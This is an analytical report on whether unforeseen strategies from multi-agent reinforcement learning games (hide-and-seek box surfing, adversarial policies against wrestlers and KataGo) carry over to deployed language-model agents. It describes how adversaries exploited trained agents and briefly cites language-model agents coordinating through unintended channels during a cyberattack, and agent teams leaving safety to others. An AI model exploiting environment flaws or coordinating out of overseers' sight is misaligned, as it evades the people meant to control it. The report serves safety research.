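# Do surprises from game-playing multi-agent reinforcement learning carry over to deployed language-model agents?

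## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each adjusting to what the others do. Researchers have applied it mostly to games, from backgammon in the 1990s to Go, StarCraft and simulated hide-and-seek, and in some of those games the agents found strategies their designers had not foreseen. Companies now run many agents of a different kind, which use language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) to carry out tasks, and these agents increasingly interact with one another. People in AI safety disagree about whether anything can be learned about the newer agents from the surprises in games. The question is hard to settle partly because "transfer" can mean several things.

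The question arises because developers typically test a new model one copy at a time, but after release thousands of copies run at once and meet each other and other firms' agents in shared codebases and markets. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, complained that developers build and test systems in isolation even though those systems will soon interact. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) described an increase in real-world interactions between agents as imminent, but acknowledged that how this will look at scale is very uncertain. Yet Will Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, found only two examples of multi-agent evaluation in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models: some basic capability tests for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5,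 and a simulated business contest called Vending Bench Arena.

Testing one copy of a model can miss much of how a team of copies behaves. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model, one manager and eight programmers. Each was asked to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, under two goals that no program could meet together: catch at least 95% of cases, and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was about one point lower. On another task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all the models, so the gap does not always grow with capability.

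That is good evidence for the developer's worry, though *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) overstates the point in claiming that nobody can predict multi-agent dynamics from single-agent evaluations. The experiment gives no support for arguing from game results to deployed agents, because its agents shared a goal and were not trained against one another, and Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the gap to agents that kept to their own part of the program and left the safety of the whole to others.

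*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a long survey of open problems, makes a typical appeal to games. It suggests that groups of language-model agents may show behaviour that would not appear without interaction, and cites as precedents the tool use and bartering that emerged among agents in simulated worlds. The tool use comes from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), by Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, in which hide-and-seek players developed two strategies that the researchers had not expected. But the 2024 survey also has a section on why findings from multi-agent reinforcement learning may not apply to language models. Both passages can be right, depending on what is meant to carry over.

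### Learning alone and learning against others

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which a system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it to repeat those that earned reward. The reward is a number assigned by rules the designers choose. A single learner in a fixed environment can improve only until it finds the best solution. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with someone who plays Go alone, placing black stones to surround as much of the board as possible. The best solution is a line of stones along the edge, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. With a second player placing white stones, the task becomes the full game of Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

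Multi-agent RL is RL in which several learning agents share an environment, so that each one's best behaviour depends on what the others have learned. Two children taking penalties in a garden show the effect. Ana shoots to one side of the goal or the other, the house side or the hedge side. Ben dives to one side or the other, and for simplicity he saves every shot on the side he picks. If Ana shoots to the house side with probability p and Ben dives there with probability q, she scores with probability

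p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = q + p(1 − 2q).

Ana's best choice depends on the sign of 1 − 2q. While Ben dives to the house side more than half the time, she does best never to shoot there. Once he notices and mostly dives the other way, she does best always to shoot there. The garden hasn't changed, but her best choice has reversed because Ben learned.

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. In a general-sum game, both sides can gain or both can lose, as when two shops lose money in a price war. Guarantees that hold for a single learner can fail when other agents are learning too. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, reaches the best policy (rule for choosing actions) under modest conditions when a single agent uses it. Hammond and colleagues point out that when several agents with partly conflicting interests use it, they can cycle and never settle.

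Designers often supply the opponent through self-play, which means training an agent against current or past copies of itself. This keeps the opponent at about the right strength. As each agent adapts, it creates new problems for the others, and Leibo and colleagues call the resulting sequence of problems an autocurriculum. Agents in an autocurriculum may stop learning anything new, just as players of rock-paper-scissors can keep returning to the same three problems.

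Suppose that any ball over the line counts as a goal, and Ana discovers that a shot off the garden shed rolls in behind Ben. This is an exploit, a behaviour that earns reward through a feature or flaw of the environment that its designers did not intend anyone to use. Ben may then block the shed with a wheelbarrow, and Ana has to find another way to score. Lone RL agents also find exploits, and Ana could have found this one while practising alone, but she had little reason to look for it while the plain shot worked.

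Language models, by contrast, are trained mostly to predict text that people wrote, with some RL afterwards. A language-model agent is such a model run in a loop with tools, memory and a goal, so that it acts as well as answers. In Srinivasan and colleagues' software, for example, each agent has a queue of tasks and messages. A new item wakes the agent, and the model replies with requests, such as running a command or editing a file, which the software executes. When the model has no more requests, the agent goes back to its queue.

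A model's weights, the numbers learned in training, ordinarily stay fixed after release. With its weights fixed, the model can still behave differently because of what is in its input or memory, which is called in-context adaptation. For example, an agent that has just read that a supplier broke a promise may bargain harder in the next round. Some designs let the agent write lessons to an external memory and retrieve them later, so *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* treats such agents as possible lifelong learners. How well they learn about each other is less clear. In one set of tests in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents that relied on prompting alone to choose which peers to work with did worse than agents that picked peers at random.

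An agent's adaptive counterpart is another agent, or a person, who changes behaviour in response to what the first agent does. In Hammond and colleagues' mathematical definition, actions and the state of the environment can vary over time whether or not agents are adaptive, but strategies change only among adaptive agents, according to a learning rule. A language-model agent with fixed weights and a growing memory doesn't fit clearly into either category, which causes much of the disagreement.

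### Three claims under one word

Transfer of skill means that abilities learned in one environment improve performance in another, as when the ball control Ana learned in the garden helps her in a school match. Transfer of strategy means that the same specific behaviour recurs in a different system, as when she again bounces a shot off a wall, this time at school. Transfer of pattern is the looser claim that a different system also produces strategies nobody had listed, for the same underlying reason, though the strategies themselves differ. Suppose Ana and Ben play cards until they know each other's habits, and one of them starts reading the other's hand from its reflection in the window behind. That player's football skills didn't help, but looking for a new move became worthwhile because the opponent had learned the ordinary ones.

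The first two claims, transfer of skill and transfer of strategy, can be refuted without refuting the third, transfer of pattern. OpenAI's researchers, who ran the hide-and-seek experiment, reported that training in the game did not drastically improve performance on their own follow-up tests. And a trick that depends on how one physics simulator handles boxes has no equivalent in a negotiation over office supplies. Both objections seem right as far as they go, but transfer of pattern does not require the same tricks to reappear. It means that agents working with email and code will come up with tricks suited to email and code once other agents have adapted and the obvious moves no longer work.

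If every surprise counted, transfer of pattern would be true but worthless, because almost any complicated software eventually surprises its developers. The definition therefore sets two conditions. First, the strategy must be missing from a list of expected strategies that somebody wrote down beforehand, or at least clearly could have. Without such a list, anything can be called unforeseen afterwards. Second, the surprise must come from agents adapting to counterparts that are also adapting. The sepsis teams fail the second condition. Their results would have surprised a developer who had tested only one agent, but the cause was how the team divided its work. An exploit that a lone agent finds just as readily fails this condition too.

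The claims would also be useful to the developer in different ways. If strategies transferred, the developer could use the games to list tricks to block. If skill transferred, the games would be evidence of how capable the agents are likely to be. If the pattern transferred, it would not provide a list of tricks, but would mainly be a reason to test agents in groups and to trust any existing list of failures less.

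### The sceptical and the affirmative position

A sceptic can argue that the games were narrow, the rewards were simple and the exploits were of a kind that people already expected. *FlexMARL* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents together, observes that multi-agent RL without language models works largely in well-structured environments with predefined sets of actions. The hide-and-seek reward was plus or minus one. OpenAI itself remarked that agents quite often exploit an environment or its physics engine in unintended ways, so one more case should not change anyone's view much. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli shares part of this scepticism, although she believes that failures of cooperation between agents could be catastrophic. She argues that toy experiments with current language models cannot give robust evidence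 about advanced agents in real settings, because the scenarios are too simple and the models respond to incidental wording. A sceptic can add that toy games without language models should provide even weaker evidence.

The argument for carry-over is that both settings involve optimisation against counterparts that adapt. On this view, the pressure to find surprises came from opponents that kept learning, and the board or physics engine only determined which surprises appeared. Deployed agents also face counterparts that respond to them, some of them human. The two settings may also become more alike. In *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (August 2025), the research organisation Epoch AI judged that many multi-agent set-ups rested on "fancy prompts" and that this was unlikely to last. *FlexMARL* describes the alternative, in which several language-model agents work on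 a task together, an algorithm divides the credit among them, and RL then updates each agent's model to earn more reward.

Real events do not settle the question by themselves. After OpenAI agents coordinated through unintended channels during a cyberattack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026, Anderson wrote that "None of this was unanticipated", and cited researchers' earlier published warnings about groups of agents. Someone who thinks the surprises carry over can take this as a forecast come true. A sceptic can reply that the danger had already been described, so it is a poor example of a strategy nobody had listed, and that its cause still has to be established.

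The argument from games to deployed agents has several steps and can fail at any of them. The first is to establish whether the games produced real surprises, by comparing what happened with what the designers had predicted. The next is to check whether learned behaviour carries over from one game to another, or to unfamiliar partners. Claims about skill and strategy that fail there are unlikely to hold for deployed language-model agents. A more general pattern could still carry over, but only if the mechanism behind it is present, so we also need to know whether deployed agents adapt to one another. Where they do, differences in environment, reward and prior knowledge may weaken or strengthen the effect. Reasoning about those differences gives at best a prediction, which we can compare with what groups of language models have done in experiments and in the Hugging Face incident. How much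 a game result should change anyone's estimate depends on all of these steps, and the right change may be small but not zero.

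## Establishing what happened in the games and what nobody had predicted

Hide-and-seek is a good place to look for strategies the designers didn't predict, because Baker and colleagues recorded roughly when each new strategy appeared and said which ones they had not expected.

### Six stages of hide-and-seek

The game ran in a physics simulator, a program that calculates how objects move and collide. One to three hiders faced one to three seekers on a floor with walls, two movable ramps and three to nine movable boxes. The layout changed each round, or episode. Each agent was a sphere that could push itself in any direction, turn, grab the nearest object or lock it in place. A team could not unlock objects the other team had locked.

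An episode lasted 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody earned any reward, so the hiders had time to run away or move objects around. From then on, the hiders earned +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the reverse. The only other part of the reward was a penalty of 10 for straying too far outside the play area, so the agents earned nothing for touching a box or a ramp.

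The agents trained by self-play, and their strategies changed in the order below. The episode counts come from Baker and colleagues, except the last, which comes from Quanta Magazine's report on the experiment, *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

| Stage | New behaviour | Episodes so far | Episodes since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | from the start | – |
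| 2 | Hiders build forts out of boxes | about 25 million | 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to get into the forts | about 100 million | 75 million |
| 4 | Hiders lock the ramps out of reach (ramp defence) | about 110 million | 10 million |
| 5 | Seekers ride on boxes (box surfing) | about 380 million | 270 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock the spare boxes too (surf defence) | about 458 million | 78 million |

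The hiders built a fort by pushing boxes together or against a wall and locking them. The seekers learned to drag a ramp up to the fort, climb it and drop in. The hiders then began using their head start to drag both ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building anything, which seemed to take away the seekers' only tool.

The seekers could still climb a locked ramp. They learned to drag a box over to it, climb up, step onto the box, ride it back to the fort and jump in.

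Agents could ride boxes because of how two rules of the simulation combined, though neither rule looks like a mistake by itself. An agent's "move" action applied a force to its own body whether or not it was touching the ground, and its "grab" action bound it to an object. An agent that stood on a box and grabbed it could therefore push itself sideways and take the box with it. A person who stands on a crate and pulls at its edges gets nowhere, because the crate pulls back just as hard and the person has no ground to push against.

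The hiders responded by locking every box they did not need for their fort before building it. This only partly worked. Their reward kept falling even after they discovered the strategy, which Baker and colleagues attributed to teams of one or two hiders running out of time to lock everything.

The long gap before box surfing matters most to a tester. The agents played about 380 − 110 = 270 million episodes between ramp defence and box surfing, 71% of all the training up to that point, without reaching a new stage. A tester who stopped at 200 million would have seen no new strategy for 90 million episodes, a longer wait than any before it, and could reasonably have reported that the game had settled at ramp defence. Waiting twice as long as the longest earlier gap, which was 75 million episodes, would not have been enough either. Testing would have ended at 110 + 150 = 260 million episodes,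 120 million before box surfing appeared.

These figures are approximate. In a separate measurement of training speed, Baker and colleagues' agents needed 132.3 million episodes to reach ramp defence, and counting from there shortens the quiet period to about 65% of the training. Quanta Magazine puts the start of box surfing at almost 390 million episodes, which lengthens the quiet period slightly. The 132.3 million episodes took 34 hours, so at the same pace the 270 million quiet ones would have taken just under three days. OpenAI could easily have trained for three more days, but a tester needs some reason to do so.

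Even when no new stage appeared, the agents went on training and may well have been getting better at what they already did. Baker and colleagues warn that reward is a poor guide to this, because it can look much the same whether both sides are improving or both have stalled. Box surfing caused only a slight rise in box movement, so their measurements of how far objects moved would not have helped much either, and somebody had to watch the games.

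### What the researchers had expected

Baker and colleagues write that they had believed ramp defence would be the last stage, and that the two strategies that emerged after it surprised them. Quanta Magazine reported that the team had predicted running, chasing and fort building, and that none of the first four stages surprised them. Bowen Baker, one of the project's leaders, told the magazine about box surfing: "We were not expecting that to happen". OpenAI also wrote that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies.

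These accounts agree, but all of them date from after the result, and none mentions a written forecast made beforehand. The team may also have exaggerated its surprise because surprise makes a better story. But the researchers were admitting that they had missed a flaw in a simulation they built themselves, and people don't usually invent that. I accept that the designers had not anticipated box surfing, though I have some doubt about how carefully anyone had tried to list the possible strategies.

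The order of events suggests that box surfing also came from mutual adaptation. Riding a box helped the seekers only once the hiders had learned to lock the ramps away, because until then the seekers could drag a ramp to the fort. The trick also relied on the ramps being where the hiders had left them. A seeker might have found it by training against hiders that had stopped learning after ramp defence, but those hiders would first have needed an opponent to learn ramp defence against. Baker and colleagues also trained agents in the same world without opponents, rewarding them for reaching unfamiliar situations. Those agents pushed objects around with no obvious purpose and built no shelters.

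A variant of the game gives a clearer case of a failed prediction. Three hiders had to protect 50 food pellets from two seekers, with seven long boxes to build from. The seekers earned a reward of 3 for each pellet they ate, and the hiders lost the same amount. Baker and colleagues designed this game to encourage big, elaborate forts, and expected the hiders to wall off as much of the food as they could. The hiders never did this, and instead used their head start to push the motionless seekers into a corner and box them in. The researchers called this "completely surprising to us". They had frozen the seekers to give the hiders time to build, apparently without considering that the hiders could push the frozen seekers.

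Small changes to the rules could also change the outcome in ways that would be hard to guess. In another variant, food kept reappearing at random places within a central square, and hiders could eat it only while out of sight. When the square was a fifth as wide as the play area, the hiders learned to build a fort around the square. When it was a quarter as wide, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

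The six stages also depended on the set-up. Baker and colleagues tried seven versions of the game with different amounts of randomness. The three versions with randomly placed walls all went through six stages, even with one hider, one seeker and a fixed set of boxes. Without walls, the most varied version reached four stages and the other three reached only two. In some of those, the hiders ran around using boxes as movable shields. When each training update used a quarter of the usual amount of experience or less, the agents never reached ramp defence. A tester who had saved money by removing the walls or using that little experience per update would therefore not have seen box surfing.

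Baker and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept. They acknowledge that the agents needed an enormous amount of experience, and that the game allows only a limited range of strategies, so it probably has no seventh stage. Hide-and-seek produced two late surprises in a small environment that its designers thought they understood, but it doesn't show that such surprises would continue indefinitely.

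### Wrestlers and penalty takers

Two years earlier, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, had trained simulated bodies, some humanoid and some four-legged, against each other in four contests: a race to opposite goals, a runner against a blocker, sumo wrestling and a penalty shoot-out. The winner generally received +1,000 and the loser −1,000. Since a body that cannot stand will never win by luck, the researchers also rewarded basics such as standing and moving forward during roughly the first 10–15% of training, and gradually withdrew that reward.

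The agents learned many behaviours that were not specified in the reward. Blockers raised an arm, and runners learned to duck under it. Penalty takers darted left and right near the ball to fool the goalkeeper. In one run, a sumo wrestler learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. When the researchers kept rewarding basic skills throughout training, the agents' behaviour was less interesting. Wrestlers stood up and moved to the centre, and kickers carried the ball towards the goal, but a properly trained goalkeeper could easily defend against them.

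The ducking and feinting that Bansal and colleagues report are weaker evidence of surprise than they seem. The paper shows that nobody rewarded these moves, but not that nobody expected them. Human wrestlers and footballers often duck and feint, and feinting is an obvious strategy for a penalty shoot-out. The more useful finding is that repeating the training with a different random seed (the number that sets the random choices in a run) often led to somewhat different behaviour. If the same code produces different strategies in different runs, a tester can't work out from the rules alone which one to prepare for.

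### Winning by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) looked for opponents that could beat the agents Bansal and colleagues had released. They froze a trained agent, the victim, and trained a new agent, the adversary, rewarding it only for winning. The adversary trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many as the victims.

In the contest between runner and blocker, the adversary played the blocker and never stood up. It collapsed into a contorted position, and the runner, some distance away, fell over too. The adversary won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for the ordinary blocker. Its particular posture mattered, because a blocker that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time.

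To check how the adversary won, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's reading of the blocker's position with a fixed value, so that the runner could not see its opponent. As expected, the runner did worse against the ordinary blocker, whose share of wins rose from 47% to 78%. But it won 99% of the time against the adversary, which had been winning by affecting what the runner observed.

A change in the scoring may partly explain why self-play had not produced this trick. Bansal and colleagues gave a blocker its full reward only if it was still standing at the end, and nothing if it had stopped the runner but was lying down. The original blocker had a reason to stay on its feet, so the runner had little practice against one that did not. Gleave and colleagues counted any failure by the runner as a win for the blocker.

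The attack worked well only in some games and against some victims. In humanoid sumo, where falling over loses the match, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of matches, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of matches against the other two victims, less often than ordinary opponents did. It did poorly in sumo between four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an adversary with fewer joints has fewer ways to confuse its victim.

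They also retrained the runner against the adversary, which cut the adversary's share of wins from 87% to about 10%. But a new adversary trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the first had, this time by lying where the runner would trip over it.

How much of this counts towards the question of the report depends on who was learning. The victim was frozen, and that turns a contest into a problem for a single learner. If s is the state of the game, a the adversary's action and b the runner's, the simulator computes the next state from all three:

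next state = T(s, a, b), with b drawn from the runner's fixed policy.

Since the runner's policy never changes, the adversary can treat it as part of the environment. The surprise of the fallen blocker therefore came from one side adapting to a fixed opponent, not from two sides adapting to each other. Only the later exchange, in which the runner was repaired and then attacked again, comes close to mutual adaptation. The experiment does establish that agents which self-play had made strong, and which beat a range of normal opponents, could still have a weakness that took little compute to find.

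### A hole in superhuman Go

Clumsy simulated wrestlers could be easy targets, so Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) chose one they expected to be unusually hard. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes their attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learned through self-play. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and judge positions, then searches ahead through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in "visits" per move, and Wang and colleagues estimated that at about 4,000 visits KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players.

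Their first adversary exploited the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary steered KataGo into passing when the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. Trained with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, it won 99.9% of games, though only when KataGo played with little or no search. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

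When they repeated the attack on the protected program, they got a different kind of adversary, which led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won 97.3% of games against the ordinary KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, a setting at which one move can take more than an hour on a good home computer. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed just one move before the capture. Yet the adversary was a very weak Go player and lost to human amateurs. A Go expert on the research team studied its games and learned to carry out the attack by hand.

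A group of stones survives as long as it has empty points next to it, called liberties. KataGo's developer, David Wu, has suggested that the network misjudges rings because it passes information around them without detecting when it has returned to a point it already counted. It would then count the same liberties repeatedly and rate the group as very safe.

To repair this weakness, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from positions with rings in them in December 2022. By May 2023 the original adversary was winning almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. It again won by capturing a ring, now at the side of the board rather than in the corner.

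Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly, including Wu's continued training on ring positions. A new adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 KataGo network at 512 visits, using a completely different trick. KataGo needlessly gave up two stones, and the rules against repeating a position then barred it from taking a stone back. Wu added examples of that trick and more ring positions to the training, but another ring attack still won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

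The second defence was an arms race, and it is the Go experiment most similar to hide-and-seek. Over nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo to withstand the latest adversary and then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against each adversary it had trained on. The last adversary nevertheless won 42% of games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary that had not trained against any of the intermediate versions won 81% at 512 visits, and its training used less than 5% as much computing as KataGo's.

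For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design had caused the weakness. Ring attacks beat the new network too. The researchers think the most likely remaining cause is self-play itself, because a program that only plays opponents just like itself may never have to learn what a ring is.

The arms race partly supports the sceptic. Both sides kept adapting, as they did in hide-and-seek, yet every adversary in the nine rounds attacked a ring. The rings differed in size, position and the shape of the stones inside them, in ways a human player would hardly notice. The race began with an adversary that already knew the ring attack, but the separate adversary started from an early version that did not use rings and still arrived at them. The one really new trick, the gift of two stones, came from an attack on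 a frozen program. So mutual adaptation does not reliably produce new kinds of strategy, and sometimes it produces only a slight variation on an old one, which can still be enough to win.

### Did people expect exploits anyway?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that any of it was new. By 2019 researchers knew that learning agents exploit flaws in their environments. When Baker and colleagues discuss the flaws their agents exploited, they cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, and a 2018 collection of anecdotes about the surprising creativity of digital evolution, by Joel Lehman and colleagues. On this view, box surfing was another example of a known problem. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist, asked in an interview with Quanta Magazine whether hide-and-seek should surprise anyone after the results in the video games Dota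 and StarCraft, although he was talking mainly about the lack of new methods.

The objection is correct about the general class but much less convincing about anything else we might want to predict, such as where an exploit will occur, when it will appear and how much damage it will do.

Neither team predicted where the exploit would appear. The hide-and-seek team wrote the rules for moving and grabbing but did not see what the two allowed in combination. A careful reviewer who tried every action in every position, including on top of a box, might have found box surfing in an afternoon, so it arguably belonged on a list of expected failures. That is harder to argue for Go. Wang and colleagues assumed that KataGo had weak spots, since perfect play is out of reach in such a complex game. Wu had already fixed several known ones by hand, including long chases across the board called ladders and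 some treacherous openings. Those fixes amount to a list of expected failures, and it did not include rings. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. They learned of it only after their adversary was using it.

Nobody predicted the timing in hide-and-seek. People believed only that the game was over, and they were wrong by hundreds of millions of episodes. The effect was no easier to predict. People could know that Go programs sometimes misjudge a position without being able to predict that a player whom amateurs can beat would defeat a superhuman program in more than nine games out of ten.

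How much of this a tester needs to know depends on the decision they face. An adult watching Ana and Ben play in the garden can safely predict that one of them will find some way around the rules. That is reason enough to keep an eye on them and move the greenhouse plants out of range, but the adult still wouldn't know to check the shed. Similarly, the general warning justifies monitoring agents, restricting what they can reach and keeping a way to stop them. But fixing the flaw requires knowing where it is, deciding when to end testing requires some idea of when agents might find it, and approving a release requires knowing how bad the result could be. The hide-and-seek team could not have learned any of this from the warnings of 2016 and 2018.

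Even knowing where a weakness lies may not be enough to fix it. After 2022, everyone working on KataGo knew that rings were the problem, and Wu and the researchers had thousands of examples to train on, but the repaired programs still lost to new versions of the attack.

A sceptic could reply that saying the pattern will carry over is also only a general prediction, since it doesn't specify which strategy will appear, where or when. Someone who criticises the old warnings for being vague can hardly offer an equally vague forecast as the lesson of the games. This reply seems right to me about the bare claim that the pattern carries over, because anyone who had already accepted the general warning learned little from one more exploit.

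The general warning applies equally to an agent learning alone, but the games add something more specific. In hide-and-seek, the exploit followed a successful defence, used what that defence had left behind, and came after a quiet period long enough to make the game look finished. A tester can act on this pattern, for example by restarting the observation period whenever one side finds a countermeasure. However, the pattern rests mainly on one well-documented case, and the Go arms race fits it only in part.

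### The runs nobody hears about

Somebody found each of the cases so far interesting enough to publish. A team that trains agents for a month and sees them do what everyone expected has little to write about. Box surfing was described in a paper, a company announcement with videos and a magazine article. Lehman and colleagues subtitled their work a collection of anecdotes, and it doesn't count the times nothing surprising happened.

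This makes it impossible to work out how often such surprises occur. Suppose researchers have published ten clear cases. The rate would be one surprise in every two runs if those cases came from 20 comparable training runs, but one in every 200 if they came from 2,000. The published cases look the same either way, so they provide limited evidence about the rate.

The papers also report selected results. For each victim, Gleave and colleagues report the best of five adversaries they trained, and Wang and colleagues generally report the strongest version of theirs. Reporting the best result is a sensible way to show that a weakness exists, but it overstates how easily a typical attempt would find it. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

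The papers do include some uneventful results. Gleave and colleagues reported that their method did badly against four-legged wrestlers, and Baker and colleagues reported four versions of hide-and-seek that never reached box surfing. The other three versions did reach it, but three in seven is not a general rate of late surprises. The researchers chose those seven versions to test the effect of randomness in a game they already knew to be productive, and a different choice of versions would have given a different fraction.

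## Checking whether behaviour learned in a game carries over to other games and partners

The simplest way to check whether game behaviour carries over is to give trained agents a different task in the same simulator or a different partner in the same game. Researchers ran such checks between 2017 and 2023. The systems they tested are now outdated (the hide-and-seek network had 1.6 million parameters, far fewer than any current language model), so the results are useful mainly as evidence about this way of training.

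### Five tests after hide-and-seek

Baker and colleagues took agents that had learned hide-and-seek and gave them five new tasks, each for a single agent. The controls, observations and types of object stayed the same. For comparison, they gave the same tasks to agents that started from random weights and to agents that had first trained in the same world with a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations (the "explorer" in the table).

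| Test | What the agent had to do | How the hide-and-seek agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes slide left or right behind walls, then report how many went each way | Slightly worse than the explorer |
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it had to discover, using ramps to cross between rooms | Slightly better than both |
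| Construction from blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter of boxes around a cylinder | Same final reward as random weights, but slightly slower to learn |

These differences are small, and most of them are based on three training runs per kind of agent. The shelter result is odd because the agents had practised building forts for hundreds of millions of episodes, yet had no head start over a network with no practice at moving boxes.

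Baker and colleagues conjecture that the agents' skills were entangled, meaning that the network had learned them in a form tied to the original game, which further training could not easily separate and reuse. They suggest that training on hide-and-seek helped where the agent could reuse general features, such as a good internal record of where things are, but not where it needed the skill itself.

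A follow-up test gives it some support. The researchers repeated the five tasks with networks saved at each of the six stages of hide-and-seek. On lock and return, which depends on navigation and memory, every later stage did better than the one before, and the final network beat the first by 20%. On the two building tasks, the stage made little difference, and even a network saved before any agent had used a tool did about as well as the later ones. On object counting, the earliest network did much better than all the others, and the ability then disappeared. So the agents' memory for places improved over the six stages, but learning the strategies that made the experiment famous did not make them better at building.

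The agents struggled with a new goal, even in a familiar world, but their behaviour survived small changes that made hide-and-seek harder. Without retraining, the hiders' reward fell only gradually when there were four to six hiders instead of at most three, or three or four ramps instead of two.

### Partners from another training run

An agent can also fail when the game stays the same but the other player changes. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind measured this in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), using agents that learned independently, each treating the other as part of its surroundings. Their main example was laser tag on a grid, where each agent could see 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind. An agent that hit the other twice with its beam scored a point and sent the other back to a starting position.

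The measurement works as follows. Run the same training n times and change nothing except the random seed. Each run produces a player 1 and a player 2. Now pair every player 1 with every player 2, let each pair play 100 episodes, and enter the pair's average combined reward in an n × n grid. The n numbers on the diagonal belong to players that trained together. The remaining n² − n belong to players that have never met. Lanctot and colleagues call this grid a joint policy correlation matrix. If D is the average on the diagonal and O the average off it, then

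proportional loss = (D − O) / D.

On the smallest map, D was 30.44 and O was 20.03, so the loss was (30.44 − 20.03) / 30.44 = 0.342. The players in a mismatched pair had learned the same game on the same map by the same method, but they lost about a third of their reward because they had learned it in different runs. On the largest map, D was 20.15 and O was 5.71, a loss of 72%. Lanctot and colleagues found that the loss grew with the size of the map, as each agent saw a smaller part of it.

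The lower combined score in laser tag means that agents that had not trained together tagged each other less often. It shows that each agent had fitted its play to one particular opponent, and that much of what it had learned was of little use against another. Because laser tag is a contest, the drop is not quite a breakdown of cooperation.

This doesn't happen in every game. The loss was 0.3% when the agents only had to collect apples and 2% when they only had to reach their destinations. Lanctot and colleagues presume that these games need no coordination, so it hardly matters who the other player is. As a rough rule, then, trouble with strangers should be worst in games where an agent's best move depends heavily on what the other does, which is also where agents adapt to each other most.

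The researchers reduced the problem considerably by training each agent against a mixture of policies instead of a single partner. On the largest map, the loss fell from 72% to 15%. Agents scored slightly lower with their usual partners (18.72 instead of 20.15) but almost three times as high with unfamiliar partners (15.90 instead of 5.71). The method builds policies in levels, and most of the benefit came from the first few. The loss fell to 25% with three levels and 16% with five, and ten hardly improved on five.

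### Private codes in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. The team scores up to 25 points by building five stacks, one for each colour, in order of rank, and three mistakes end the game. Players can spend a turn giving a hint, such as pointing out all the blue cards in a partner's hand. A pair that plays together for long enough can give the hints a second meaning. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), "blue" comes to mean "play your leftmost card". This convention works very well for that pair, but it stops working when either of them plays with someone who hasn't learned it.

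Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a lever game to show why it is hard to coordinate with an unfamiliar partner. Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents trained together through self-play settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time. But a separate training run may settle on any of the nine, so two agents from different runs match only one time in nine and score about 0.11 on average. They would score 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, the only one that stands out. Self-play never leads them to it, because agents trained together can score 1 with any of the other levers.

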